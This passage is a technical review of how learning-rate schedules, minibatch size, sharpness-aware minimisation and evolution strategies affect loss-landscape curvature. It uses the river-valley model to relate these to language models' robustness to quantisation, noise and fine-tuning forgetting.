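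Robustness stayed level for a long stretch of SmolLM3's training, which is strong evidence that data volume alone doesn't cause the sudden loss of robustness late in a run. More data may still have a slower effect, especially in small models. To separate the effect of data volume from that of learning-rate decay, researchers could vary the length of the constant phase while keeping the number of tokens in the decay fixed.

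### The river valley

Under a warmup-stable-decay learning-rate schedule, the loss stays higher during the constant phase than it would under a cosine schedule. It then drops sharply during the decay and often ends up lower. Wen, Li and colleagues (2024) explain this in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* by comparing the loss landscape to a deep valley with steep sides and, at the bottom, a river that slopes gently downhill.

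With a high learning rate, the model moves quickly along the valley, but gradient noise also bounces it between the valley's sides, which keeps the measured loss high. Lowering the learning rate lets the model settle near the valley floor, so the measured loss falls to reflect the progress it has already made along the valley.

For SGD in a straight valley, the average loss is the height of the floor plus a term for the hillsides. Each steep direction with gradient noise of variance σ² adds about ησ²/4. (Wen and colleagues give twice this amount.) The added loss doesn't depend on the curvature, because steeper hillsides keep the run closer to the floor. Progress along the floor at each step is also proportional to η.

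Suppose the floor starts at a loss of 4, each step lowers it by η/100, and noise keeps the run's loss 5η above the floor. The table shows two runs after 400 steps.

| Learning rate | Height of the floor | Extra loss from noise | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.60 | 0.50 | 4.10 |
| 0.01 | 3.96 | 0.05 | 4.01 |

If the faster run's learning rate now drops to 0.01, its loss soon falls to about 3.65. The slower run looks better at this point but needs more than 3,000 further steps to get that low.

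Wen and colleagues looked for such a valley by training a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and measuring the loss along straight lines between saved copies of the model. The loss dipped in the middle of the line between two copies from the constant phase, as expected if they lay on opposite sides of the valley. It fell smoothly along the line from a copy at the start of the decay to one at the end.

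They suggest that the valley's shape comes from differences in how predictable words are. In their simplified language, a model learns which names are common in each city. At the best solution, the trace of the Hessian for a city is

1 − (sum of the squared probabilities of the names)

The trace is about 0.02 if 99% of a city's people share one name and the rest share another, and 0.9 if ten names are equally common. Uncertain words therefore produce steep hillsides in the loss, while nearly certain facts lie along the flat river, where a high learning rate helps most. Xu and colleagues suggested that the same differences in uncertainty could make SGD favour sharper solutions.

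Later experiments support the role of noise. In *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) either divided the learning rate by 16 partway through training or made the minibatches 16 times as large. The two loss curves were almost the same. Dividing the learning rate by 4 and making the minibatches 4 times as large gave a similar curve, but dividing the learning rate by 4 alone did not. This fits the river valley model, where both the noise term and the progress per token depend on the learning rate divided by the minibatch size. Other theories based on gradient noise would make similar predictions, so these results don't confirm the shape of the landscape.

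Averaging the weights of several saved copies should also bring a model closer to the valley floor. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues tested this at a constant learning rate. The averaged model had a lower loss than the individual copies, but a higher loss than models whose learning rate had decayed. After 3-bit quantisation, however, it had a lower loss than any of those models.

The simplest river-valley model doesn't explain this difference in robustness. In the theory for SGD, the curvature of the hillsides hardly changes, so a run that descends to the valley floor should be about as sensitive to small noise as it was before. The decayed models must therefore also have moved to a sharper region.

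### Curvature over a whole run

Measuring the largest Hessian eigenvalue of a large language model takes a lot of compute. In *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) instead measure critical sharpness, which is two divided by the smallest learning rate at which the next step would raise the loss. For plain gradient descent on a roughly quadratic loss, critical sharpness equals an average of the Hessian eigenvalues, weighted by how much of the gradient lies along each eigenvector. Finding it usually takes five or six evaluations of the loss.

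In OLMo-2 7B, critical sharpness fell rapidly early in training, then rose through the rest of pretraining and a shorter second stage on selected data. The learning rate was falling for almost all of this time, so the stability limit was rising. Kalra and colleagues also trained smaller models with warmup-stable-decay, and found that the largest eigenvalue, adjusted for the optimiser's separate step sizes, fell while the learning rate rose, stayed near the stability limit while the rate was constant, and rose when the rate decayed. Cohen and colleagues had already found that sharpness rose in a small image network when they cut its learning rate.

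The damage from random noise and quantisation depends more on the trace than on the largest eigenvalue. In the 160-million-parameter model that Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues trained, the trace and the damage from quantisation both stayed level while the learning rate was constant, then rose abruptly as it decayed. The largest eigenvalue had already risen somewhat before the decay, but all the eigenvalues they tracked rose during it.

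Early in the training of models with 93 and 170 million parameters, however, Zhou and colleagues found that the largest eigenvalue was very low at the random starting weights, jumped after the first step and then fell steeply. The loss also became less sensitive to a move in a random direction. When they raised the learning rate to its peak within 16 steps, the loss spiked and then stalled. This plateau came from curvature too high for the learning rate, not from flatness. Higher peak rates generally needed a longer warmup.

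The early flattening doesn't necessarily make a model more robust by every measure. Quantisation damage to SmolLM3 rose quickly at the start of training, perhaps because the model had at first learned little that quantisation could damage. The flattening may also end too early to show up in the tests by Springer and colleagues, whose shortest training runs covered 4 billion tokens.

Ordinary pretraining therefore affects robustness differently in each phase. Small models move to flatter regions shortly after the start. Robustness then changes little or declines slowly while the learning rate is constant, and drops when the learning rate decays. A cosine schedule spreads the decline over most of the run.

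A slow drift toward flatness, like the one in the two-weight model with noisy labels, should have lowered the trace during the constant phase. In the 160-million-parameter model the trace stayed level, which is evidence against a strong net drift toward flatness. It doesn't rule out a weak one, because the model was still learning and the sharpness its task requires may have been rising at the same time.

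Minibatch size also seems to affect flatness late in training. Zhou and colleagues compared models after 20,480 steps and found that small minibatches led to wider, shallower basins than large ones did. They explain this with the same kind of curvature term that creates entropic barriers. Noise of strength τ, which is proportional to the learning rate divided by the minibatch size, in effect adds ½τ ln g to a basin's loss for each direction with curvature g. Halving the curvature in 100 directions lowers this extra loss by about 35τ. With τ = 0.001, training could then favour the flatter basin even if its loss were 0.03 higher.

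But the runs also trained on different amounts of data. Over the same number of steps, the run with the largest minibatches processed about 160 billion tokens and the one with the smallest about 10 billion. The basin could be narrower partly because the model had learned more.

### Pretraining for flatness

If learning-rate decay makes models fragile, changing pretraining might protect them. Watts and colleagues tried three changes: using SAM, raising the peak learning rate and shortening the decay. They then fine-tuned each model on new data and measured what they call forgetting, the rise in its loss on the original kind of text.

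Pretraining with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) made a 60-million-parameter model lose less of its original ability when fine-tuned on computer code. After 192 billion tokens of pretraining, fine-tuning raised the original loss by 0.5 in the ordinary version and by 0.1 in the SAM version, although both did equally well on the code. SAM also reduced the damage from quantisation to between a third and a half of its usual size in the longest runs, and it made the models more tolerant of Gaussian noise.

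Watts and colleagues compared models that had the same loss before fine-tuning and found that those trained with SAM forgot less. SAM therefore did not help only by slowing training, which could also reduce forgetting because less trained models are less sensitive.

The other two changes involved a similar trade-off. Raising the peak learning rate past the value that gave the lowest pretraining loss continued to reduce forgetting and quantisation damage. Decaying the learning rate over the last 20% of training gave the best model before fine-tuning, but decaying it over the last 5%, the shortest decay tested, gave the best balance between learning and forgetting.

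They also measured curvature along the direction in which fine-tuning moved the weights. This curvature rose with more pretraining, but more slowly with SAM. It was lower with higher peak learning rates. The usual curvature formula mostly overestimated the damage, especially in models trained for a long time without SAM, so it works better as a rough upper limit than as a prediction.

A model can also be robust to one kind of fine-tuning and fragile to another, because the direction of fine-tuning depends on the new data. Kalra and colleagues measured how large a step on a mixture of mathematics and ordinary text could be before it raised the loss on ordinary text. When the mixture was mostly mathematics, the curvature that limited this step was about ten times as high for ordinary text as for the other tasks they tested. Adding ordinary text to the mixture lowered this curvature.

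Using SAM throughout pretraining roughly doubles the computation, and the resulting models had a similar or slightly higher loss before any changes. By that measure, seeking robustness slowed the search. Watts and colleagues kept much of the benefit by using SAM only during the decay, which added about 10% to the computation. SAM had also worked well late in training in the earlier experiments with image networks.

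They then trained OLMo-2-1B, which had already seen 4 trillion tokens, on 50 billion more, using either SAM or the standard method. Before fine-tuning, the standard model averaged slightly higher on a set of benchmarks (43.2 against 42.9), but the SAM model held up better in most tests that changed the weights afterwards. SAM reduced forgetting by 31% and 22% on two mathematics datasets and by 35% on an instruction dataset, but did not reduce it on a music dataset. It also reduced the loss from 4-bit quantisation by 40%.

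### Fine-tuning with evolution strategies

Fine-tuning could also favour robustness if it used evolution strategies (ES), which maximise the average score of randomly perturbed copies of the model. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) report the first successful use of ES to fine-tune all the weights of language models with billions of parameters. They mainly compare ES with reinforcement learning, the more common method.

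The later study *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) reports that ES was competitive with reinforcement learning in mathematical reasoning and many other areas. It compares the two on how often at least one of several attempts at a mathematics problem is correct. This measures the range of problems a model can solve, not how well it tolerates changes to its weights.

ES can work at this scale only if enough perturbed copies still give answers worth scoring, so the original models must already tolerate noise as large as ES uses. This doesn't show that ES makes them more tolerant, especially if fine-tuning is short and the noise is small. To find out, researchers could take language models with equal scores, some tuned with ES and some with reinforcement learning, and apply the test that Lehman and colleagues used on their walking robots.
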